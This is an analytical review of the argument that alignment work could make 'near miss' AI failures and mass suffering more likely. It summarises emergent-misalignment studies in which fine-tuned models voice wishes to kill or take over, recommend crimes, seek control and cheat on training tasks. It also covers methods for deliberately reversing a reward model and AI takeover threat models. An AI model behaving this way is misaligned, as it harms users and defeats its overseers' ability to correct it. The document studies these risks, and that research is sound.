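The argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen at some point. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Third, safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails. Fourth, we should not do things we expect to make the world worse. If all four are true, we should not adopt the safety measures.

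Cappelen and colleagues doubt the reply that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because every safety measure relies on fallible people at some point, and because perfect safety requires precise control while destruction does not. A reader of a LessWrong post about *AI Safety* objects that they overlook a central proposal of safety advocates, pausing AI development. A pause would halt development rather than make it safer to continue.

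This argument is about how powerful the AI is when it fails. Its goal doesn't matter, and could be to make paperclips throughout. The premise that later failures are worse is more plausible for deaths than for suffering. The LessWrong post *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* argued that a weaker AI would cause more suffering because it would fight a longer war and need humans for longer.

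The two arguments also imply different risk curves. If failure is certain and each safety measure only postpones it until AI is more powerful, then each measure makes the expected result worse and the curve never comes down. Under the near-miss argument, alignment work can eventually succeed, so the curve can fall after the peak.

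## Where present AI development lies on the curve

Premise 4 is that alignment work first turns alien goals into near misses and later turns near misses into full alignment. Premise 5 is that the work may still be adding near misses faster than it removes them today. Both premises depend on what companies would build if nobody did alignment research.

### Byrnes's dartboard

In 2021 Michael St. Jules, who writes about ethics and reducing suffering, asked how people in AI safety weighed the possibility that their work raises the overall risk of mass suffering. It might do so by making extinction less likely, because some futures in which AI kills everyone contain little suffering.

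Steven Byrnes answered by describing three kinds of AI. Option A tries to do what a human wants it to try to do, option B tries to do something "weirdly and vaguely related" to what a human wants, and option C tries to do something totally random. Byrnes did not think C was likely even if nobody worked on AI safety, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they want. He expected the first techniques anyone would try to be good enough to get from C to B, but not from B to A. That leaves a choice between A and B, and he thought A was better for avoiding both extinction and mass suffering.

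He then compared building an AI to throwing a dart. The bullseye is an AI that wants what its makers intended, and it scores very high because almost everyone wants peace and prosperity and almost nobody wants astronomical suffering. Some other areas of the board, which stand for AIs that want something close to what their makers intended, have very negative scores. A dart that misses the board, like a paperclip maximizer, scores zero. Teaching players to aim a little better could therefore be harmful if they would otherwise miss the board. Byrnes thought hitting the board would be easy, so better aim would bring the dart closer to the bullseye. In the three-outcome model, this means research moves almost no probability from alien goals to near misses, so its main effect is to turn near misses into full alignment.

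St. Jules was not convinced. He saw the three options as a continuum, with safety work gradually shifting probability from C toward A. Almost anything between the two ends could count as B, so if safety work raises the risk near C, there needs to be a reason why it would not also do so near A. An AI closer to human values might be more interested in creating sentient beings, and other agents might have more reason to threaten it. Byrnes replied that he had no conclusive argument, only a view about the expected effect.

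His dartboard can show what is at stake between them. Suppose the board has a radius of 10 cm and the throws scatter around the bullseye in a bell curve, with the same standard deviation σ horizontally and vertically. The chance that a dart lands between distances r₁ and r₂ from the centre is

e^(−r₁²/2σ²) − e^(−r₂²/2σ²).

The table compares two possible places for the bad area, a ring at the edge of the board (8 to 10 cm from the centre) and a ring around the bullseye (1 to 2 cm from the centre).

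| σ | Misses the board | Hits a bad ring at the edge | Hits a bad ring around the bullseye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 61% | 12% | 1% |
| 5 cm | 14% | 14% | 6% |
| 2.5 cm | under 1% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 cm | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| 0.4 cm | 0% | 0% | 4% |

A player with a σ of 5 cm hits the board 86 percent of the time. Practice makes this player safer almost at once if the bad area is at the edge of the board, but if it surrounds the bullseye, the player becomes about eight times as likely to hit it before that chance starts to fall. So even if Byrnes is right that ordinary commercial effort gets the dart onto the board, the risk could still rise from there. That depends on whether the worst errors are crude ones or, like an inverted goal, ones that only a very accurate design could produce.

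Byrnes also limited his claim to the type of AI he works on and considers most likely. Training might instead produce a system that has its own goal and behaves well only because doing so serves that goal. He accepted that such a system could end up with a random goal, such as having an all-white field of view, even after reasonable efforts to prevent it. If powerful AIs are likely to deceive their makers in this way, C is a realistic possibility again, and so is the rise from C to B.

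### How far away the target is

Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods are a long way from success at alignment. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), they write that an AI would not have to be perfectly aligned for the future to go extremely well, and that designers who knew what they were doing could in principle build one with some tolerance for error. But they describe the field as still in its "alchemy phase", with researchers growing AIs they do not understand instead of crafting them.

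They also warn that a partly aligned AI would not lead to a partly good future. An AI might be nice 95 percent of the time now, for many different reasons, and still cause a catastrophe once it became powerful. Researchers can learn a lot from weak AIs, but those AIs will differ in critical ways from the first ones powerful enough that humanity cannot recover from a mistake.

Their answer is about catastrophe in general and does not discuss suffering. If they are right, we can infer little from a friendly chatbot about the goals of a later, much stronger system, and those goals might be alien. AI development would then be near the left end of Tomasik's curve. This would make premise 5 more plausible, because most of the rise would still be ahead. It would also make a near miss less of a danger at present, because researchers this far from the target would be unlikely to come close to it soon.

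### Surviving without full alignment

Commenters on the forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* disagreed about what kind of AI would be in charge if humanity survives. One expected a single AI that had narrowly missed alignment and was creating large amounts of suffering.

Another commenter doubted this because the usual alignment failures would leave nobody alive. The AI might pursue a measure of success instead of success itself, for instance by keeping its reward signal switched on. Because a person is complicated to specify, such a measure would probably not require people to exist. Or an unintended optimizer, which the commenter called a daemon, might arise inside the system and take it over, probably with completely alien goals.

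The second commenter then put the objection in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Survival is certain if the AI is aligned and very unlikely if it is not. Survival is therefore strong evidence of alignment, unless alignment is very improbable. For example, suppose 300 out of 1,000 possible futures have an aligned AI, and people survive in 5 percent of the other 700. People then survive in 335 futures, and the AI is misaligned in 35 of them, or about 10 percent.

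The first commenter accepted the theorem but not the numbers, arguing that full alignment is a tiny target and that near misses leave people alive but without something essential to a good life. If only 10 futures in 1,000 have an aligned AI and people survive in 20 percent of the rest, people survive in 208 futures, and the AI is misaligned in 198 of those, or about 95 percent.

The theorem alone cannot settle the dispute, because the result is very sensitive to the chance of surviving a misaligned AI. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a guess of about 25 percent for the chance that a takeover would lead to extinction. If people survive in 75 percent of the misaligned futures, and 300 in 1,000 futures are still aligned, the AI is misaligned in about 64 percent of the futures with survivors.

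Human survival is also not a measure of how much suffering there is. A misaligned AI might keep people in reasonable comfort. It might also kill everyone and then fill the universe with new minds that suffer, but the calculation leaves out this case because it counts only futures with survivors. Another participant said that AIs competing after human extinction might themselves be able to suffer.

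### A reward with the wrong sign

Experiments can directly test part of the argument: whether teaching a model what people value makes it easy to turn the model against those values. The oldest example was an accident, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A team at OpenAI trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People chose the happiest of four continuations, with instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. A second model, trained on these choices, supplied the reward.

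The training also penalized the model for drifting too far from the original model's way of writing, which kept the text readable. Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest ratings while keeping its language natural. The model soon produced what the team called "maximally bad output", which was nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

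This is SignFlip on a very small scale. The model could find the worst output because people's ratings had, in effect, identified it. If the labelers had rated explicit text the same as gloomy text, the reversed reward would not have favoured it over gloomy text, which supports the Arbital suggestion about giving all bad outcomes one label. The accident also shows that competent people can miss a sign error, at least for a night. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only when training had finished. They suggested something like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeler stop the process.

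But they noticed as soon as they looked, and the model could not prevent a correction. We cannot learn from the accident whether a more capable system would hide a reversed goal, or how common sign errors are.

### From insecure code to malice

More recent experiments have produced a partial reversal without a sign error. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although the fine-tuning examples contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues called this effect "emergent misalignment". Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it.

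Most of the model's answers were still acceptable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions chosen in advance, 6 percent of the answers were misaligned.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned even when the training data isn't code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Bad advice in each subject caused broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money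 when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously absurd advice.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a complete example of bad behaviour, yet it too became misaligned in many of the subjects. They concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it.

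To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns (2.1 million in this case), many of which people can interpret. On 44 test questions, they compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 most interesting patterns from those that had become stronger. They then tested whether each pattern caused misaligned answers by adding it to the original model's activity, a technique called steering, and ten stood out.

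The most powerful pattern, named the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, in the style of a comically evil villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other patterns were connected with sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns how a wide range of characters speak, including malicious ones, during its first stage of training, because it has to predict an enormous amount of human writing. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice then favours the kind of character who would give such advice, and the model picks up that character's other habits too. The written reasoning of some reasoning models mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

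Researchers at Anthropic developed a related tool called persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. It compares the model's average internal activity when the trait is present with the average when it is absent, and the difference between the two is the vector v. To change the model's behaviour, a developer replaces its activity h with

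h + αv,

where α is a number the developer chooses. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative one suppresses it. Developers can also use the vector to monitor whether a trait is becoming stronger.

This comes closer to Yudkowsky's worry than emergent misalignment does. A developer who has found the vector for malice can use it to make a model kinder, but the same vector with the wrong sign on α would make the model more malicious. However, an obvious test would reveal the mistake, and the vector describes a character trait, not a complete account of what people value.

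### Whether alignment work creates the opposite

For premise 4, it matters when a model acquires its capacity for malice. If alignment training creates that capacity, more of that training could make a reversal easier. If the model had it before alignment training, stopping alignment work would not remove it.

Most of the evidence suggests that present AI development is at the earlier stage. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In the reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. If teaching a model to refuse harmful requests had created the danger, we would expect the safety-trained models to become more misaligned.

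*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such patterns to the kind of text that models learn from. Steering aligned models with a single pattern produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. The team then searched a million web documents for passages linked to the patterns responsible and kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful power. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This worked even for models that had been through only the first stage of training.

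A language model learns a great deal about what people hate from training on what they write. Companies train on human writing because it makes their products capable, whether or not anyone does alignment research. This supports Byrnes's claim that purely random goals are not the default, at least if a model's knowledge influences its goals. It also weakens the idea that alignment researchers are responsible for giving AI dangerous knowledge of human values.

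Schreiber and Goldstein report one result that points the other way. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code and on secure code and scored their completions of 240 unfinished sentences. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code. The correlation between initial alignment and change in alignment was −0.60 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), and it was just as strong when they took model size into account.

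This correlation supports premise 4 less than it first appears to, because a model can lose more alignment than another and still end up better aligned. For example, a model that drops from 9 to 6 on a ten-point scale loses more than one that drops from 5 to 4, but it still has the higher score. A model with a high score also has more room to fall. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the correlation may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning in general, not a special weakness of well-aligned models.

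Good early training may not prevent the effect either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment that used four different datasets for the first stage of training. All four resulting models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had been least misaligned before it.

### Reversing the judge

A reward model, which supplies the scores in training from human preferences, resembles a stored goal more closely than a chatbot does. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested how easily they could reverse one. They gave two reward models 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. Each pair contained a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, which they labeled as better.

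Before this training, one of the models, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, scored the sound answer higher in all 799 test pairs. Afterwards it scored the harmful answer higher in 86 to 97 percent of pairs from seven subjects it had not been trained on, such as law, relationships and home safety. Its overall score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about 5 points out of 100, so that test would have given little sign of the problem. When Puri and Prakash trained the corresponding chatbots on the same pairs, the reversal was much weaker.

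A small change was enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers over sound ones. A reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow, and compares it with a fixed arrow that stands for a high score. The smaller the angle between them, the higher the score. Before the training, the average sound answer was 77.9 degrees from the fixed arrow and the average harmful one 92.8 degrees, a gap of about 15 degrees in favour of sound answers. The first 10 of the 63 training steps narrowed this gap to a few degrees, with sound answers still ahead. The remaining steps put harmful answers ahead by slightly over one degree.

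Training on harmless data also narrowed the gap. When Puri and Prakash trained the model on pairs of sound medical answers with the politer one labeled as better, the gap shrank to about one degree, though sound answers stayed ahead of bad ones on average. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore leave a reward model with so little margin between good and bad answers that a shift of a degree or two would reverse their order.

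Even so, the training only partly reversed the model's original goal. The model had originally scored sound answers 37 points higher than harmful ones on average, and afterward it scored harmful ones only about 3 points higher. On broader questions, such as what to do as ruler of the world, it still mostly preferred the sound answer. Across eight such questions, its preference for harm rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent after medical training and to 37 percent after financial training. On the standard test's safety questions, accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points but did not reverse. The model seems to have learned to prefer plausible bad advice, which is much narrower than the opposite of human values.

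Puri and Prakash did not train a chatbot with a reversed reward model, so the danger to later systems remains an inference. They reversed the preference on purpose, with 1,000 wrong labels. Their experiment is therefore evidence about sabotage and badly contaminated data, and it does not show that a careful developer would reverse a preference by accident.

### How far the experiments reach

Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models to write insecure code and confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of their 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned to write insecure code. Stopping early would have avoided it in 71 percent of the affected training runs while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. Training on bad medical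 advice misaligned all 12 models, and stopping early never avoided this without losing more than 10 percent of the skill, perhaps because reckless medical advice is itself so close to the harm that the test measures.

Larger models showed more of the effect, with a correlation of 0.67 in the code experiments and 0.90 in the medical ones. This is a reason for concern, because if this trend continues, the most powerful systems could be the easiest to push toward malice. But the sample is small, and developers can monitor their largest models more closely.

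Misaligned models can recover quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. With the same number of examples of correct health advice, the rate fell to 0.5 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. It also found almost immediate recovery at first, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper describes the whole effect as considerably more brittle than earlier work had implied.

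A fix may also hide the behaviour without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a test of three methods that developers use. All three reduced misaligned answers, but some misbehaviour still appeared in response to particular triggers, including harmless prompts.

Researchers also disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody can yet test them against one another. The misaligned behaviour also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. If these models had learned the exact opposite of human values, their behaviour should be much more alike.

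None of these experiments tests whether a model has a lasting goal. Researchers mostly ask a question, grade the answer and start again, so finding that a model talks like a villain in 6 percent of its answers does not show that it would pursue a villain's plans for years. The villain character also differs from the inverted goal in SignFlip. Villains in stories usually want money, revenge or power, and one who ruled the world might still want admirers and comfort. A system that maximized −V would pursue these things only if they made the future worse.

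The experiments make one part of the near-miss argument more credible. A model that has learned what people approve of has usually also learned what they condemn, and fairly little training can shift its behavior toward what they condemn. The experiments do not show whether a future AI could keep a harmful goal while becoming powerful enough to act on it, or whether that goal would include creating suffering minds.

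### What developers are aiming at

The danger also depends on what developers want their AIs to value. An AI that does the task a user sets, within limits, has no general goal of filling the universe with happy minds, so developers can't get that goal slightly wrong. Byrnes drew this distinction in his reply to St. Jules, using "ambitious value alignment" for the attempt to give an AI human values in all their richness. He agreed that this attempt brings two extra sources of mass suffering, sign errors and threats from other AIs. But he saw safety research as the broader effort to prevent catastrophic accidents, an effort that might end with a strong recommendation against ambitious alignment.

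St. Jules replied that the two are hard to separate in practice. Research on how machines can learn human values might help someone attempt ambitious alignment later, even if most safety researchers by then thought it too risky.

OpenAI's public guidelines are mostly about limited obedience. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Модel Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), emphasizes customizability and the freedom to explore and debate, with guardrails against real harm. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes the Spec's "chain of command", which determines which instructions take priority. A model that followed these rules perfectly would serve many different people's purposes within fixed limits, without needing a theory of the best possible future.

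Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to have good values and sound ethical judgement as well as to be helpful. It also asks them, for now, to prioritise not undermining human oversight, so that people can correct the models' values if training has produced the wrong ones.

Both approaches depend on some knowledge of human values, because a model cannot avoid harm without some idea of what harm is. They differ in how much that knowledge should guide the model's choices. As developers come closer to an AI that acts on its own judgement of what is good for everyone, an error in that judgement could matter more, and premise 5 describes their work better. The premise applies much less well to limiting an AI to its task, keeping it open to correction or checking the sign of its reward, since none of this requires the AI to have a detailed goal about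 human happiness.

Commercial pressure could still change the target. A company might start with an assistant that only carries out instructions, then give it longer projects with less supervision. The assistant would have to make more decisions that its instructions did not cover, so the company would have more reason to teach it broad values. Present development could therefore be on a fairly safe part of the curve but moving toward the part where near misses are most likely.

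## What suffering-focused thinkers conclude about alignment work

People who prioritize preventing suffering have to judge alignment work without knowing whether it currently raises the risk of mass suffering. Gloor, Tomasik, St. Jules and DiGiovanni reach different conclusions, but none of them recommends working against alignment work.

Suffering-focused thinkers judge alignment work mainly by its effect on the worst futures. In a 2018 example, Gloor supposes that 10 percent of possible futures look like the present, with suffering only on Earth, and another 10 percent contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Lowering the chance of astronomical suffering from 10 to 9 percent would prevent far more suffering than turning every Earth-bound future into a paradise. Gloor calls moral views "downside-focused" if, in practice, they mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely.

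### Probably positive, with high variance

Gloor concluded in 2018 that alignment work is probably positive for downside-focused views. His argument assumes that an AI with an alien goal would cause a good deal of suffering. If it killed everyone, it would probably then settle space, where it might create suffering workers and simulations. A nuclear war or a pandemic would instead set technology back, perhaps permanently, and space might stay empty. Preventing an AI takeover therefore removes a source of suffering, while preventing other kinds of extinction makes space settlement more likely. Gloor tentatively thought that preventing those other kinds might do more harm than good from the perspective of someone concerned only with suffering.

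He called alignment work high-variance because its results could differ so much. It makes an AI that gets human values right more likely, which is the best of the outcomes he called "aligned-ish AI". But it also makes it more likely that an AI gets those values slightly wrong, faithfully serves cruel or thoughtless makers, or has the right values and faces threats from a rival because of them. An AI with an alien goal has a narrower range of outcomes, since it would not create a utopia or deliberately create a hell.

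Gloor judged alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers give little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they give them a lot, which he was optimistic they would do. Several layers of protection make sense when a problem is unfamiliar and complex, whatever one's moral views. Keeping an AI open to correction and gaining time to think help achieve a very good future and avoid a very bad one.

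This optimism depended on a condition that is now its weakest point. Gloor expected the overlap to last as long as researchers did not feel strongly pressured by a belief that powerful AI was coming soon. In an *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session, DiGiovanni called the present pace of AI progress unprecedented. A company in a hurry has good commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, but much less reason to spend months guarding against a failure with a one-in-a-million chance.

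### A package of measures

By 2023 Gloor was less sure whether additional alignment work lowers or raises s-risk. He pointed out that AI companies would try to align their systems even if every researcher motivated by concern about AI risk stopped work. Near misses would therefore remain possible without those researchers. This weakens the claim that they create the danger, but it also reduces the credit they deserve for any suffering that alignment prevents.

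He thought the question mattered less than it seemed, because an effect that could easily go either way is probably small in expectation compared with the effect of measures aimed directly at s-risks. He therefore proposed combining alignment work with such measures in a package that would reduce s-risks overall. For example, if the alignment work added 0.03 units of expected suffering and the targeted measures removed 0.1, the package would remove 0.07. If the alignment work turned out to reduce suffering, the package would remove even more.

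Some of the targeted measures would help even if alignment failed. Developers could try to keep AIs from acquiring spiteful or sadistic tendencies, and they could avoid building AIs with very little to lose. To a paperclip maximizer, an empty universe and a human utopia are about equally worthless, so it may take reckless risks in bargaining. An AI with a less extreme goal might be just as misaligned but more willing to compromise.

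The package depends on these measures working, and Gloor acknowledged that this is hard to foresee. Planners would have to predict both how people will build powerful AI and what those AIs will do afterwards. He answered that agents tend to keep their goals in many environments, so shaping the goals of the first powerful AIs could have a lasting and fairly predictable effect. A mistake in shaping those goals would then last just as long.

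Gloor designed the package for a community whose members have different values, so it includes alignment even though someone who cares only about suffering might question that. Many members want alignment because it could lead to an enormously good future, and they could have it while people with other priorities worked on preventing the worst outcomes.

Tomasik reaches a similar practical conclusion on his website, Reducing Suffering. He thinks there are probably more effective ways to reduce near-miss risk than changing the total amount of alignment research. One is to promote research on how to avoid near misses.

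The three-outcome model shows why this advice is attractive. If one near miss in a million is fully inverted, halving the share of inverted goals lowers total suffering from 1.27 to 1.08 units when t is 0.25, before the peak, and from 1.28 to about 1.03 when t is 0.5, after it. Raising t by 0.05 through general alignment progress instead increases suffering slightly at the earlier point and reduces it slightly at the later one. The sizes of these effects are arbitrary, but research on inverted goals helps on both sides of the peak, so people can pursue it without knowing where the peak is.

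This calculation assumes that researchers can reduce near misses without making them more likely in some other way. With a reliable method for catching sign errors, a company might give an AI a much more ambitious goal than it otherwise would. The method would still do good on balance unless the company relied on it too heavily, but less good than calculated.

### Keeping away from the worst designs

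Alignment work also includes very different projects, which a single verdict would lump together. Yudkowsky's principle in the Arbital entry is that an AI's design should be far from any that would lead to a fate worse than death. This counts against giving an AI a full account of human values as its goal, since a flipped sign could reverse that goal.

Yudkowsky expects that a decoy would fail to protect against a flipped sign. The makers could add a second part, W, to the AI's goal that ranks some harmless object as the worst thing that could exist. His example is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with paper instead of torment. But he expects a capable AI to leave W out of its successors, because W itself would be the only thing likely to bring about this supposed catastrophe. Once W was gone, a flipped sign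 would again lead to torment.

He prefers that an early AI have a limited task and not be taught all human values, especially what people consider worse than death. It would avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If the sign of its goal were flipped, it would lack the information needed to seek out the worst futures. Gloor agreed, and suggested starting with AIs that change little and help prevent an arms race, which would give people more time to decide what to do next.

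A reader of the entry objects to this protection because an AI without any idea of fates worse than death could not choose extinction over one of them. Such an AI also would not help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Language models learn what people hate from ordinary human writing, so developers can no longer easily keep this knowledge out of an AI, though they may be able to keep it from becoming part of the AI's goal.

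### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In his beginner's guide, DiGiovanni argues that solving alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks from AI. It is not sufficient because human values may allow vast suffering and malevolent people could use an aligned AI. He also doubts that alignment work is "robustly positive", meaning good on any reasonable view of how it might turn out, because small improvements in alignment could make near misses more likely.

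He still sees a benefit in alignment work, because preventing an AI takeover would give people time to think about how to settle space without causing suffering.

His claim that alignment is unnecessary depends on the worst outcomes being easier to prevent than misalignment in general. Bringing the chance of misalignment close to zero might require a fundamental change in how people develop AI, whereas preventing s-risks might only require steering an AI's preferences roughly, for example so that it does not want revenge or let bargaining break down into war. DiGiovanni considers research on cooperation between AIs more robust than alignment and much more neglected.

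But rough steering may also be hard. Developers who cannot identify an AI's goals may not be able to tell whether it is spiteful, and an AI that hides its goals could also hide spite. If so, preventing s-risks would require solving many of the same problems as alignment. DiGiovanni also notes that the targeted problems are worth prioritizing only if they are hard or obscure enough that other people would not solve them anyway.

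### Whether anyone can know

St. Jules doubted that anyone could weigh all this up. In his 2021 exchange with Byrnes, he wrote that safety work might trade one kind of s-risk for another, or extinction for something worse. He thought the uncertainty about each was so great that reasonable people could disagree about whether almost any given project does more good than harm. Philosophers call this kind of uncertainty cluelessness. Learning about sign errors had mainly made him more clueless about nearly every intervention, and he was considering a mixture of projects that would offset one another's risks.

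Byrnes thought this too pessimistic. He imagined two teams with an hour to prepare for a complicated new board game. One team studies the rulebook, while the other throws it away and watches television. The team that studied has no proof that its plans are good, but Byrnes would bet on that team. He argued that it is likewise better for someone to think in advance about what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit than for no one to.

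Byrnes divided technical safety publications into two groups. The first group is useful on some plausible views and harmless on all the others, and he thought researchers could simply publish this work. The second is useful on some views and harmful on others, and he thought researchers should examine each project's particular dangers and try to remove them. Byrnes put most current technical work in the first group, while St. Jules saw possible trade-offs in nearly all of it. Byrnes disclosed a conflict of interest, since he works in the field.

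The board game analogy supports Byrnes's argument best for projects that aim directly at preventing a near miss. It is less convincing for alignment work in general. Studying the rules makes a team more likely to win, and a team that nearly wins is no worse off than one that loses badly. But according to the near-miss argument, nearly solving alignment could be the worst outcome.

DiGiovanni has since developed the case for cluelessness much further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He argues that any single estimate of an action's total consequences would be arbitrary, because we have not thought of many of the futures that matter and can describe the others only vaguely. He proposes using every reasonable estimate and calling one action better than another only if it does better on all of them.

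His example is AI control, which means measures to stop an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Suppose the work lowers the chance of a future under rogue AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of a future under benevolent people by 1 point, under malevolent people by 0.1 points, and of anything else by 0.9 points. DiGiovanni gives the rogue future a value of 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and the others 0. If the benevolent future is worth 2, the total effect of the work is

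(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because people turn out to reflect poorly on their values, the total is −0.0122. Changing this one estimate, which nobody can make precisely, turns the same work from helpful to harmful. DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, and that this is the point, since no narrower range would be easier to justify. He used values meant to be typical of people who hope for a large and flourishing future, so the example doesn't assume a suffering-focused view.

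DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that no action is preferable to any other on the grounds of its total consequences for everyone. This would apply to alignment work, research on near misses, and doing nothing. He had earlier treated cooperation research as more robust than alignment, but neither would be preferable on these grounds. People can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

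Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report on a competition for critiques of this argument, which drew 76 essays. Magnus Vinding, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, shared second place. He had entered under a pseudonym, so his essay was not a statement of the center's position. He objects that under DiGiovanni's rule, a single dissenting estimate can turn a clear preference into no preference. Vinding would instead allow degrees of justification. One of his measures takes the midpoint, m, of each action's range of estimates and half the width of that range, w, and calculates

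(m_A − m_B) / (w_A + w_B).

An invented example shows how Vinding's approach could support targeted research more strongly than general alignment work. Suppose doing nothing has a value of exactly 0 and research on near misses has a range from −1 to 9. The midpoint of that range is 4 and its half-width is 5, so the research's degree of justification over doing nothing is 4/5, or 0.8. General alignment work with a range from −9 to 11 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 10, so its degree of justification is only 0.1. DiGiovanni's rule favours neither over doing nothing, because both ranges include negative values.

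Jesse Clifton, one of the three judges, doubted that anyone could specify the ranges precisely enough for this. If the lower end for near-miss research were −9 instead of −1, the research's degree of justification would fall from 0.8 to zero.

Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, argues that we can at least rule out actions that are not the best choice on any reasonable estimate, and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one. Clifton found the argument interesting but replied that being best on a single estimate is very weak support, and he was reluctant to let it override other moral views. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one estimate and terrible on another, where leaving to campaign for a pause might be better. Aldred and Tremlett report that the judges, including DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their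 minds.

A reader in the *AMA* raised a more practical doubt, saying that in their experience people working on these questions have mostly refined their ideas from 2016 and discovered few new ones. DiGiovanni answered that knowing about a danger in outline is different from knowing how it would happen. Near misses fit both views, since people were discussing them online by 2012 but the experiments in which narrow training made models broadly malicious came much later.

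### What the two centers do now

The Center on Long-Term Risk has moved from debating alignment work in general to doing some of it. In 2023 Gloor still thought that s-risk specialists knew too little about modern AI systems, though the center had recently begun working with language models. The center's *2025 Plans* made experiments with such models the main part of its research. The center also wanted closer relationships with AI companies, because many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on them.

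The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes two main lines of work, one of which is the study of how models develop undesirable personas. The center collaborated on the original research into emergent misalignment, and it considers malicious personas an especially worrying alignment failure from an s-risk perspective. It also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple way to stop bad behaviour in training examples from spreading to other situations. Researchers at Anthropic found that the method also helps when models learn to cheat on their training tasks. In unpublished work, the center is testing whether training on zero-sum games makes a model spiteful.

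The other line of work concerns "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before. For example, two AIs might agree that if talks broke down, they would divide territory as a war would have, without fighting it. The center plans to develop specific proposals for AI companies.

The center remains cautious about its own plans. It has studied cases in which promoting these bargaining methods might undermine them, and in 2026 it intends to work out when its research on personas and bargaining would be safe to apply. In its annual review, the center does not try to settle whether alignment work as a whole is good or bad. Research on preventing a model from turning malicious is both alignment research and research on near misses, so Tomasik's distinction between the two is becoming harder to draw.

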